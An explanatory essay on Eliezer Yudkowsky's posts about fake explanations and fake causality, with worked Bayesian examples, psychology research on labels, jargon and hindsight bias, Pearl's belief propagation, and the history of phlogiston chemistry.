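# Fake explanation and fake causality: Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of answers that explain nothing

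## What the posts call a fake explanation

A fake explanation is an answer that names a cause but would fit any outcome equally well. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the late 2000s he wrote essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others. Readers came to call these essays the Sequences, and he later collected them on the website LessWrong and in a book.

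"Mysterious Answers", a part of the Sequences, is about answers that leave a question as open as before. Yudkowsky posted *Fake Explanations* on 20 August 2007, *Guessing the Teacher’s Password* on 22 August and *Fake Causality* on 23 August. *Fake Explanations* describes the basic fault. *Fake Causality* describes how people miss this fault by inferring a cause from an effect and then crediting the cause with predicting that effect.

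All of this assumes a test for beliefs that Yudkowsky had already given his readers. A belief should constrain anticipation, meaning it should lead its holder to expect some observations and not others. Someone who believes a kettle has just boiled expects it to be hot and would be surprised to find it cold. If no observation would surprise someone who holds a belief, they have learnt nothing about the world by adopting it. The test resembles Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be open to refutation, except that it comes in degrees, since some results are more surprising than others.

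### The metal plate

*Fake Explanations* opens with a story about an instructor who shows physics students a square metal plate next to a hot radiator. The students touch the plate and find the side next to the radiator cool and the far side warm. When the instructor asks why, some suggest convection in the air and others suggest strange metals in the plate. None of them says that they don't know or that it seems impossible. The far side is warm because the instructor turned the plate around before the students came in.

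Yudkowsky credits the story to *Science Jokes*, a collection by Joachim Verhagen, and uses it again to open a longer essay, *The Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. In the comments under *Fake Explanations*, he said he had no idea whether it had ever happened, and guessed that in a real class at least one student would see through the trick. The story therefore illustrates an error but isn't evidence of how often students make it.

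In Yudkowsky's example, a student tries to explain why a plate next to a radiator is warmer on the far side, and stammers that maybe it is "because of the heat conduction and so". But heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, so after the plate has stood there for a while, the near side ought to be warmer. If heat conduction can explain a warm far side as well as a warm near side, it gave the student no grounds to expect either. "Because of magic" gives no grounds either, so the two answers are equivalent as far as anticipation goes. Yudkowsky thinks they differ only in literary genre, since Spock would say the first on *Star Trek* and Giles would say the second on *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. He also lists "because of phlogiston", which refers to the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought left a body when it burned.

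This argument has a gap, because we see the student apply the phrase to only one result. Perhaps the student has the physics backwards and sincerely thinks that conduction makes the far side warm. That belief would be false but would have real content, since the student would expect the far side of the next plate to be warm too, and could be proved wrong. To call the explanation fake, Yudkowsky has to assume that the student would have said "heat conduction" whichever side had been warm. That is a reasonable guess about someone who is stammering, but nothing in the story confirms it.

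### Likelihoods and maximum entropy

The post gives no numbers, but invented ones make the reasoning exact. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to an observation. Dividing one hypothesis's likelihood by a rival's gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours the first over the rival. Suppose that "someone turned the plate" gives a warm far side a probability of 0.95, while "magic" and "heat conduction", in the loose sense that fits any outcome, each give it 0.5. The fourth hypothesis, included for comparison, is heat conduction as a physicist would mean it, applied to a plate that nobody has touched.

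| Hypothesis | Near side warmer | Far side warmer | Credence in "turned" against it, from even odds, after a warm far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the plate | 0.05 | 0.95 | – |
| Heat conduction, elastic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Magic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Heat conduction, plate untouched | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

Under Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio of "turned" to the elastic answer is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so even odds become 1.9 to 1, and the credence in "turned" rises from 50% to 1.9 / 2.9, or about 66%. The ratio of the elastic answer to "magic" is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so their odds would still be 1 to 1 after a thousand plates.

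Most students, however, would not walk into a physics class giving even odds that the instructor had tampered with the apparatus. Say they give the trick one chance in twenty, or odds of 1 to 19. If their alternative is real heat conduction in an untouched plate, the warm far side multiplies those odds by 19 and raises the probability of a trick to 50%, which gives them good reason to suspect that something is off. If their alternative is the elastic phrase, the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the probability rises from 5% to about 9%. I think the real harm in the elastic answer, which the post's talk of magic rather obscures, is that a student who holds it feels almost no surprise at an observation that ought to be startling.

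Yudkowsky calls such an answer "a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy". Entropy measures how widely a hypothesis spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. For two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), in bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, while a split of 0.95 and 0.05 gives about 0.29 bits. A maximum-entropy hypothesis therefore spreads its probability evenly and predicts nothing. Scientific vocabulary disguises the fact that the answer amounts to "it could be either".

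The contrast is much sharper with temperature measurements than with only "warm" and "cool". The diffusion equation relates the temperature at each point of the plate to the temperatures around it. In the simplest case, a uniform slab that loses no heat through its edges, the equilibrium temperature falls in a straight line from the hot face to the cool one, so two readings determine all the others. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who takes some readings and concludes that the plate was in equilibrium two and a half minutes ago, that someone then turned it, and that it is now approaching equilibrium again. That conclusion implies many predictions, including that the far side will cool over the next few minutes while the near side warms, whereas the student's "the heat conduction and so" implies no such predictions.

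### The teacher's password and the defence of the students

*Guessing the Teacher's Password* blames schooling for such answers. Teachers give marks for words, so students learn to search their memories for the words that will earn the mark, as if guessing a password. Their answer is then verbal behaviour and expresses no belief about the plate. Yudkowsky reports that he fell into the same trap at nine, with the statement that light is waves. He had the right password, but he could make no more use of the sentence than if it had contained a nonsense word.

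Readers of the blog defended the students at once, and their defence is better than the post allows. The first to do so in the thread under *Fake Explanations* was a commenter whom others call AC, who pointed out that a student who answers "I don't know" has no chance of being right, while one who picks the likeliest available hypothesis has some chance. Such a student need not believe the guess or think that guessing is physics. Yudkowsky (later commenters treat the reply as his) answered that "I don't know" is still the rational thing to say when one does not know, whatever the school system rewards, and that a random guess can easily do worse than maximum entropy.

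Both of them are right, but about different questions. Another commenter observed that what to believe is a separate question from what to say for marks. What to say depends on the marking. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing helps only when the student is more than 50% sure. The threshold is also 50% under the scheme of one teacher in the thread, who gave half credit for "I don't know but I will find out" and none for a wrong answer.

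Yudkowsky's remark about doing worse than maximum entropy makes sense under another scoring rule raised in the thread, in which students spread probability over the answers and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one. If the scale is set so that an even split over two answers scores zero, a student who puts 0.95 on the right answer gains about 0.93 bits, and one who puts 0.95 on the wrong answer loses about 3.3. Confident guessing can therefore lose far more than it gains. But a critic replied that someone who guesses from an incomplete model, correctly built from past observations, will never on average do worse than the even split. That also seems correct, but it leaves open whether the student in the story had any model to guess from.

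AC also argued that "heat conduction" is backed by equations that anyone can write down and test, while "phlogiston" is not. I leave open whether that is fair to phlogiston. Yudkowsky replied that the student has to know the equations and use them. Someone who knows the equations may think of them when using the phrase, and should then see that they do not predict a warmer far side. Someone who has memorised them without applying them is no better off than someone who never learnt them. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it means that "fake" describes how a particular person uses words, so the same two words can be an explanation from the instructor and a password from the student. Conduction is also part of the true explanation, because it warmed the far side earlier, when that side faced the radiator.

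On the most sympathetic reading, the students were thinking aloud. "Maybe it's heat conduction" can be the first step towards "no, it can't be heat conduction". Conchis, a commenter on *Fake Explanations*, imagined the teacher asking what heat conduction suggests should happen here, and thought that a class would learn more from this than from silence. Conchis objected only to guesses that have no content when the guesser thinks they do. Yudkowsky replied that the problem is "guessing passphrases instead of anticipation-controllers", and Conchis answered that this had been the point all along. *Guessing the Teacher's Password* also allows that "heat conduction?" may be a first step for someone who does not think that a password is wanted. A teacher who read the post years later went further, arguing that recalling the right concept from a strange example is itself an achievement, because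 details can be attached to the concept afterwards. The remaining disagreement is about what the student was thinking, which we cannot determine from a joke.

Another late comment is more awkward for the post, because it shows that one of the answers the story ridicules could be right. Hands sense the flow of heat rather than temperature, which is why a baking tin feels hotter than the cake inside it when both are at the same temperature. If the near side of the plate were a poor conductor painted to look like metal, and the far side a good one, the near side could feel cooler while being hotter. "Strange metals in the plate" is then a reasonable hypothesis, and a thermometer would distinguish it from the trick, because the far side would be hotter if someone had turned the plate and the near side would be hotter if the materials differed. One reader, who had known the story since the age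 of about eleven, was dismayed to have laughed at those students for years after thinking of only one hypothesis. Another drew the opposite lesson, that someone without the physics could not have found this possibility by reflection and should have stopped at "I don't know".

### Do empty answers satisfy people?

Yudkowsky also claims that an answer of this kind feels like an explanation to the person who gives it. In *Fake Causality* he adds that fake explanations don't come labelled as fake. He offers no data. Psychologists have since run relevant experiments, though mostly on people who hear explanations rather than give them.

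Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, began with Molière's joke about a bachelor who tells the doctor examining him that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". They ran three experiments, each with 160 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one story about odd behaviour. In one, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Half the participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read that he has "Depathapy, a tendency to" do those things. The researchers invented the name. On a 1-to-7 scale, the explanation with the name scored 4.40 for satisfaction and the one without it scored 3.40.

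The second experiment replaced "a tendency" with "a condition that is defined by a tendency", in case people took the name to signal a recognised condition. The gap remained, at 4.39 with the name and 3.58 without it. In the third, the condition "causes" the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues report means of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it. The 3.74 looks like a misprint, because their own comparison of the unnamed explanations in the last two experiments requires a figure of about 4.34. Either way, they conclude that people like a name because they infer from it that some underlying cause exists. The word "causes" was enough to replace the name, without specifying what the cause was.

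Another of their results complicates Yudkowsky's account. In the first experiment, participants also judged how likely another person with the same trait would be to act as Randy did, and naming the trait raised that rating from 4.29 to 5.31. So the invented word changed what people anticipated without giving them any information to justify the change, which is arguably worse than leaving their anticipations alone. The unnamed explanation also wasn't wholly empty, since a tendency to obey commands at least rules out that Randy stole the painting for money.

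A Russian replication with 314 participants, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), also found that people were more satisfied with the named explanation. It did not find that the name made them more inclined to believe in a common cause, which counts against the interpretation that Giffin and colleagues prefer. The Russian researchers suggest that a strange name leads people to classify the behaviour as a disease and apply what they already know about diseases. In a separate group of 133 people who gave their ratings a week after reading the story, the name still affected several judgements, but its effect on satisfaction with the explanation was not significant.

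Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported in 2018 that people rate an explanation more highly when the community has adopted its label, even if the label only names the thing to be explained. In two of their four experiments, most participants could not report that this had influenced them. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value*, tested the idea on diagnosis. A psychiatrist asks why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites and is told it is "because he has perreptophobia". Some participants learnt that mental health experts accept the name, and others that the psychiatrist's colleagues had just coined it. All were told that nothing else is known about perreptophobia. The accepted name seemed the better answer to them. A second experiment, with a different invented phobia, found the same preference even when participants read that the symptoms occur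 together by accident. Mental health professionals generally rated uninformative labels poorly but still preferred the accepted ones (p = 0.039), although their preference disappeared once something drew their attention to the manipulation. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found the same effect among American partisans. A circular explanation seemed more informative to them if either party used its label, and more persuasive if their own party did.

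The closest match to the student's answer is scientific jargon, where the evidence is more extensive and reflects better on the public. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One item asked why some candy sparks when crushed. The circular answer was that crushing the candy can result in visible light, and the jargon version added colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. Without jargon, circular explanations got an average satisfaction rating of only 2.81, so people do notice when an answer explains nothing. Jargon raised the rating by 0.68, still well below the 4.40 that other participants gave to complete explanations in plain words. Adding jargon to those complete explanations did not improve their ratings.

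Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people see a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis", used in place of "hydrolysis", worked as well, so the satisfaction cannot have come from understanding the terms. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question about the explanation, roughly the question Conchis wanted the physics teacher to ask. It also shrank when they had to write their own explanation. Ratings of the circular answers with jargon then fell by 0.42, while ratings of the plain circular answers rose by 0.13.

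## Fake causality and counting the same evidence twice

People credit a cause with predicting the effect they inferred it from, according to *Fake Causality*, because they keep poor track of their evidence. Yudkowsky borrows his picture of the correct procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with probabilities attached, and its users calculate from it what a piece of evidence implies. The post's example has three variables:

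Rain → Sidewalk wet → Sidewalk slippery

Reasoning can follow the causal arrows in either direction. Someone who hears rain expects a wet sidewalk, and someone who slips on the sidewalk suspects rain. But if they already know that the sidewalk is wet, slipping is no further evidence of rain, because slipperiness is evidence of rain only by being evidence of wetness.

People count the same evidence twice when they reason from an effect to its cause, then back to the effect, and treat the result as new evidence. For example, an unreliable report of a wet sidewalk makes rain more likely. Rain makes a wet sidewalk more likely, which seems to be another reason to believe in rain. If this reasoning keeps repeating, one weak report produces near certainty.

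Pearl compares the problem to soldiers counting their own line. Suppose a soldier sees one man in front and one behind, so he counts three including himself. He asks the man behind how many he sees, hears "three", and adds the two counts to get six. The correct method uses two separate counts. The man at the front says "one" to the man behind him, who says "two" to the next, and so on, while another count goes forward from the rear. In a line of ten, the fourth man hears "three" from the front and "six" from the rear, and adds himself to get ten. He passes "four" backwards and "seven" forwards. He never passes on "ten", because that total already includes the men he would be telling.

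In a network, forward messages carry predictions from cause to effect and backward messages carry evidence from effect to cause. A node must never send evidence back to the node it came from. One reader of the post recognised this rule from computer networking, where it is called split horizon and routers do not advertise a route to the neighbour they learnt it from.

Some numbers show what breaking the rule costs. Let rain have a prior probability of 0.2. The sidewalk is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not. A shaky report of wetness arrives with probability 0.6 if the sidewalk is wet and 0.2 if it is dry. The likelihoods of the report are then:

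- with rain, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56
- without rain, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio is 0.56 / 0.24, or about 2.33. It raises the odds of rain from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of about 37%. The probability of a wet sidewalk rises from 26% to 51%, and the calculation should stop there. Someone who treats the 37% as a fresh reason to expect wetness, and combines it with the report again, will put wetness at 66%. Applying the same likelihood ratio to the odds of rain a second time raises the probability of rain to 58%, and a third time to 76%. That is higher than the 69% justified by seeing for certain that the sidewalk was wet.

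### An empty cause and a fitted one

According to Yudkowsky, this is what went wrong with phlogiston. The heat and brightness of fire may be evidence for phlogiston, but then they can't also count as predictions of phlogiston. He also calls the arrow from phlogiston to fire "unconstraining". Taken literally, the two complaints are inconsistent. If fire is equally likely to be hot with or without the named cause, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was between "magic" and the elastic "heat conduction". A hot fire is then no evidence for such a cause, so there is no evidence to count twice.

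Evidence gets counted twice only when someone has fitted a cause to the result afterwards. Suppose a theory has two equally probable versions, one in which fire must be hot and one in which it must be cold. In advance, the theory gives hot fire a probability of 0.5. Its rival, pure ignorance, also gives 0.5. The theory and its rival start at even odds, so each version of the theory starts at 25%. When the fire turns out hot, the cold version drops to zero and the hot version rises to 50%, so the theory as a whole stays at 50%. The mistake is to use the observation to pick the hot version, forget the cold one, and then count the same observation as evidence for the theory, as if the theory had given hot fire a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio against ignorance then looks like 2, and the theory appears to rise to 67%.

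The error grows quickly with the number of observations. If a theory has a version for every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no observations, it has 1,024 versions. One of them is bound to fit perfectly, and its apparent advantage over ignorance is 1,024 to 1, although the theory's real advantage is still 1 to 1.

This also answers a good objection in the comments. One reader pointed out that phlogiston cannot show that people update badly, because a wrong model gives wrong answers even to someone who updates perfectly. The post needed an example with a sound model and a faulty conclusion, and the theory in two versions is one. It also shows that fitting a theory to the evidence isn't wrong in itself. Someone who settles on "fire is always hot" has made a prediction that the next fire could disprove. The theory stays empty only if its defenders choose a new version after every result.

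### Do people mix up the two messages?

Yudkowsky says the nontechnical name for this mixing of messages is hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Israeli students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence saying which of the four had happened, often falsely. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

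Another of his measures comes closer to fake causality. The students rated how much each fact in the account had mattered to the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7, and they gave more weight to facts that suited the outcome they had been told. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha one.

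Fischhoff himself noted that the shift might be legitimate, since news of an outcome can teach a person something about wars of that kind. He therefore asked 80 other students, who also knew an ending, to answer as if they did not. Their estimates for the announced outcome were still 9.2 points too high. With Ruth Beyth he also collected people's predictions about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked the same people to recall them. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. (Yudkowsky's own post *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to this second paper.)

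In FORRT's catalogue of replications, the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the results and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60). In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference, or at best a small one when they pooled all the comparisons (d = 0.12). The other failure, from 2024, also added questions about depressive symptoms and has a nearly identical summary, so the two may not be independent. The bias is probably real, but a reader of the Sequences could easily think it larger and more dependable than it is.

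Hindsight bias can also have causes other than mixed-up messages. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learnt only the true values of other, similar objects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of that work, adds that the bias went together with better estimates for new objects. On that account, learning something useful leaves people unable to recover what they used to think.

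Psychologists have also tested directly whether people follow the rules of a causal network. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) say their earlier review of the field found that people are often accurate but have two bad habits, one of which is using information that the network makes irrelevant, like the slipperiness of a sidewalk already known to be wet. In their first study, 51 Chicago undergraduates looked at 32 cases of a chain of three bodily variables and then judged one end of the chain from the other two variables. When the middle variable was high, the right answer was 0.75 whether the far end was high or low. The students said 0.78 when the far end was high and 0.59 when it was low, even though they were paid for correct answers. Across the study, 44 of the 51 leaned this way.

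The second habit concerns an effect with two possible causes. A patient with a cough may have flu or asthma, and learning that she has asthma should make flu less likely, because the asthma already accounts for the cough. In the experiment, the probability of one cause should have been 1 when the other was absent and 0.60 when it was present. The students' averages were 0.69 and 0.70, so they were counting the effect as about equally strong evidence for one cause whether or not the other had already explained it. The post doesn't discuss this kind of double counting.

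Both habits are bookkeeping errors, but neither shows that messages bounce. A student told that a variable is "high" might reasonably suspect that it is only just high if its neighbour is low. When 50 more students were given exact numbers instead of "high" and "low", they made no statistically significant error on the chain, though they still made one when a single cause had two effects. More than a dozen studies have found the first habit, and *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) explains it without any messages. In Rehder's model, people imagine a few possible situations, starting with those in which everything seems to fit together. The model implied that the error should vanish in a certain network of four variables if one of its four causes made its effect less likely, because then no situation fits every link, and the error did vanish. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under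 time pressure* (2024) lists another known error, conservative inference, in which people's estimates stay too close to 50%. Counting the same evidence repeatedly would instead push estimates too far from 50%.

The best evidence for an actual bounce comes from psychiatry. *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) tested 25 patients and 25 healthy people on a guessing game. Participants saw two baskets, whose sizes showed which of two lakes a fisherman preferred, and then the proportion of red fish in each lake. They rated how likely a red fish was to have come from one lake or the other. Under Bayes' theorem, they should have added the two pieces of evidence, measured as log odds, once each. Their confidence instead rose too steeply with the evidence, which suggests they counted some of it more than once.

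A model in which expectation and observation feed back into each other fitted the answers of both groups better than models without feedback, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The patients greatly overcounted what they saw, and those with worse hallucinations and delusions overcounted it more. In the healthy group the feedback was moderate, and the answers were close to Bayesian overall. So the fault Yudkowsky describes seems to exist in ordinary people, at least in a weak form and in judgements about fish. None of these experiments tests the much bigger claim that it keeps people believing a bad theory for decades.

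### Predicting for tomorrow

The post ends by advising that, because of hindsight bias, it is not enough to check a theory against facts you already know: "you've got to predict for tomorrow, not yesterday". A reader asked whether evolution would fail this test, since biologists can call anything they find the product of evolution.

Other readers replied that a prediction can be about the past, as long as nobody has looked yet. Common descent implies that no one will dig up a human in the same layer of rock as our fish-like ancestors. Darwin expected the differences between species to be the same in kind as those within species, only larger, and molecular genetics later confirmed this. So "tomorrow" has to mean the day the evidence arrives, regardless of when the event happened.

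The questioner objected that many of the usual examples are facts that biologists already knew. According to the best reply in the thread, explaining known facts is legitimate as long as the hypothesis accounts for more bits of data than it takes to specify. By this measure, the theory with 1,024 versions gains nothing, because choosing a version takes ten bits and that version accounts for only ten bits of data. Common descent is a short hypothesis that accounts for an enormous number of resemblances, including ones that naturalists had recorded long before Darwin.

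Philosophers have argued about this for nearly two centuries as a question of prediction versus accommodation, where accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory that predicts a surprising result must be true, while Mill thought such successes were good only for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. At the other extreme, Ronald Giere argued that facts built into a hypothesis cannot support it, because they could not have refuted it.

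Two simple cases show that Giere's view is too strict. Colin Howson imagines drawing tickets many times from an urn, replacing each one, and then proposing that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. Deborah Mayo imagines calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. Both hypotheses come straight from the data, and the data support them about as well as data can. Neither case counts the evidence twice, because nobody doubts that the urn has some fixed proportion or the class some average, and the data are needed only to find out what it is.

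John Worrall generalises the point. Physicists can use the bands of light and dark from a sodium lamp to work out the wavelength of sodium light. The bands then support the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if there is other evidence for the wave theory itself. Similarly, in the example of hot and cold fire, the probability of the fitted version rose from 25% to 50%, while the probability of the theory itself stayed the same.

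Many recent philosophers think prediction matters as a sign of something else. In Patrick Maher's example, one person sees 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another person calls all 99 correctly before anyone tosses the coin, then makes the same guess about the hundredth. We trust the second person far more, because 99 lucky calls are so improbable that she probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange noticed that this difference in trust almost disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, since anyone can then see the pattern. Peter Lipton gives the reason closest to Yudkowsky's, which is that a scientist who fits a theory to a known fact may have fudged the theory to do it, and is a poor judge of whether that has happened.

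Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify the danger as overfitting, where a theory follows the accidents and errors in its data too closely. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against that risk. The penalty for extra parameters in the schizophrenia study is one such guard. Yudkowsky's advice is a sound precaution for someone reasoning alone and without statistics, but he goes too far in calling it the only way to be sure. A biologist or historian who took him literally would throw away a great deal of good evidence.

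### The remark about AI

*Fake Causality* also claims that a properly designed AI would notice the problem instantly, with no special code, just by keeping its belief network in order. One reader thought this claim depended on the word "properly", much as claims about a "true Scotsman" depend on "true". Robin Hanson objected that Pearl's algorithm works only when the causes and effects form a tree, and that for other networks the problem is provably hard. Another commenter stated the condition more precisely, saying that the algorithm is exact on any network that has no loops once you ignore the direction of the arrows.

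The soldiers show why loops matter. If ten of them stand in a ring, each can add one to the count he hears and pass it on, never back to the man who gave it to him. Even when everyone obeys this rule, the count comes back to the first man from his other side and keeps rising past ten. In a loop, a rule that each node can follow by looking only at its neighbours no longer prevents double counting.

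Soldiers in a ring can still get the right count if one steps out, which turns the ring into a line, and adds himself at the end. The equivalent in a network is to fix one variable at each of its possible values in turn, run the algorithm each time and combine the answers. Alternatively, programmers can merge variables into clusters until the clusters form a tree. Both methods are exact, but the computation required can double with every yes-or-no variable involved, and a cluster of 30 such variables has over a billion combinations. For large networks, people usually settle for approximations based on random sampling. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's point. He expected most real causal models to be manageable, but called the general problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a full artificial intelligence.

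His remark is correct about double counting when the network has an arrow from phlogiston to fire and no loops. A program that runs the algorithm will not count the heat of the fire twice. But its results depend on the probabilities it is given. If its designer looks at a fire and then enters a probability of 1 for "hot, given phlogiston", the program will calculate correctly and still give phlogiston more support than the evidence justifies. To avoid that, someone has to add the cold version of the theory to the network as well, before lighting the fire.

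## Whether phlogiston theory fits the description

By the 1760s phlogiston was the most influential idea in European chemistry, and its supporters left a large record to check Yudkowsky's example against. *Fake Causality* claims that they looked at the result of a reaction first and then explained it with phlogiston, rather than using the theory to predict the result. It also claims that they could not use the theory to rule out any result, because it could explain everything.

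Phlogiston theory began in the seventeenth century with the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher, who held that matter had four basic ingredients, water and three kinds of earth, one of which made things burn. Another German chemist, Georg Ernst Stahl, adopted the scheme and called the inflammable ingredient phlogiston. He thought that a burning body gives off phlogiston, and that charcoal leaves little behind because it is almost pure phlogiston. Tin or lead heated in air crumbles into a powdery calx, which chemists now call an oxide. Stahl regarded this process, calcination, as a kind of burning in which the metal loses its phlogiston. Later chemists treated breathing the same way, so they thought an animal and a candle spoil the air in a closed jar for the same reason. Chemists still group the three processes together, since burning, calcination and breathing all consume oxygen.

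Even Lavoisier, the French chemist whose oxygen theory replaced phlogiston, called two of Stahl's findings "eternal truths". One is that calcination is true combustion. The other is that combustibility can pass from one body to another.

### Predictions that chemists made

If combustibility passes between bodies, anything that burns well should be able to turn a calx back into metal. Stahl described how a metalworker could turn the ash that forms on molten tin back into tin by stirring in a little oil, pitch, resin, tallow or animal fat. These materials have little in common apart from being combustible, so someone who held the theory had a reason to try an unfamiliar fat but not sand. Stahl's most celebrated experiment followed the same pattern. Vitriolic (sulphuric) acid does not burn, but with powdered charcoal it yields sulphur, which does, while the charcoal loses its power to burn.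 Stahl concluded that sulphur was the acid plus phlogiston. He had the composition backwards, because the charcoal takes oxygen out of the acid, but anyone who followed his reasoning would still have got sulphur.

Smelters had been heating ores with charcoal long before Stahl, so these successes may owe as much to workshop practice as to the theory. Joseph Priestley, an English minister and one of the great experimenters on gases, provides a clearer example of a phlogiston chemist deriving a prediction and testing it. In 1772 he guessed that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was ordinary air loaded with phlogiston. If so, he reasoned, a substance with a strong affinity for phlogiston should draw some of it out and leave the air less inflammable. He tried this twice and published the result that both attempts had failed.

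Priestley's most famous prediction dates from 1783. Hasok Chang describes it in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, drawing on an earlier analysis by the philosopher Alan Musgrave. By then Priestley believed that inflammable air was phlogiston. A calx is a metal without its phlogiston, so a calx heated in inflammable air should absorb the gas and turn back into metal. Priestley put minium, a red calx of lead, in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water, and heated it with a large burning lens. The minium became lead and the gas almost completely disappeared. Ammonia disappeared to a lesser extent when he tried it, and other gases did not. He concluded that the calx was absorbing something from the air, and that it could only be phlogiston.

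Priestley didn't notice that the experiment produced water. Minium contains oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to form water, and nobody could notice a little more water in a vessel standing over a trough of it. By modern atomic weights, 100 grams of minium use up about 1.2 grams of hydrogen and leave 90.7 grams of lead and 10.5 grams of water. If the calx had simply absorbed the gas, as Priestley thought, he would have had 101.2 grams of lead. The theory had correctly predicted what would appear and what would vanish, but was wrong about the weight by about a tenth. In 1774 Priestley had written that he always worked over mercury when water might affect a result, and when he repeated this experiment over mercury, he found the water.

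Musgrave credits Lavoisier with predicting it. Chang objects that Lavoisier worked it out only afterwards, once he had heard about Henry Cavendish's experiments in London, in which inflammable air and oxygen combined to form water. Lavoisier's theory had led him to expect that burning inflammable air would produce an acid, and he had tried and failed to make one in 1777 and again in 1781–82.

### Explanations that came after the result

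Yudkowsky's own example, the flame that goes out in a closed container, supports his second claim. Robert Boyle had already shown that fire needs air. Stahl knew that a given quantity of air supports only so much burning, and he explained this by saying that air can hold only so much phlogiston. Something then had to remove phlogiston from the atmosphere, and he suggested that plants did. The explanation therefore led him to a new idea about plants, but he did not discover from it that flames go out in closed containers.

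Cavendish missed a clearer chance to test the theory. In 1766 he proposed that the inflammable air released when metals dissolve in dilute acid was the metals' phlogiston. Together with Stahl's recipe for sulphur, this implies that inflammable air and vitriolic acid should combine into sulphur, and that the sulphur should weigh as much as the two combined. Cavendish had the skill to check this, but he reported no such test.

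Priestley obtained oxygen by heating the red calx of mercury in a vessel otherwise filled with mercury. He called the gas dephlogisticated air because he reasoned that it could take more phlogiston from nitrous air (nitric oxide) than ordinary air could, and so must have contained less of it. The name implied that something had removed phlogiston from air, although the vessel had contained no air. He also kept changing his mind about what the gas consisted of. In 1775 he thought it was nitrous acid and earth, with a little phlogiston; in 1777, mostly earth; and in 1779, earth and some acid, though elsewhere in the same book he suggested it might contain no acid. Priestley, who also made the prediction about minium, was doing something very like what Yudkowsky describes.

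### What ought not to have happened

Stahl's account of metals did rule something out. If a calx is a metal without its phlogiston, heat alone should never turn it back into metal, because something has to supply the missing phlogiston. This held for most common metals. But the red calx of mercury turns into liquid mercury when heated by itself, and chemists knew this long before Priestley collected the gas it gives off.

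Defenders of phlogiston had several ways to explain why heat alone could turn the red calx of mercury back into metal. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, author of the leading chemical dictionary in France, suggested that phlogiston from the furnace passed through the walls of the vessel. Priestley, in *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water*, published in 1796 during his exile in Pennsylvania, argued that the red calx was an exception, formed when mercury absorbs air but keeps nearly all its phlogiston. He pointed to another calx of mercury that heat alone cannot fully restore, and that needs inflammable air or charcoal. This was a reasonable point, but the exception weakened the rule, since a chemist could now say that any calx that turned to metal with heat alone must have kept its phlogiston.

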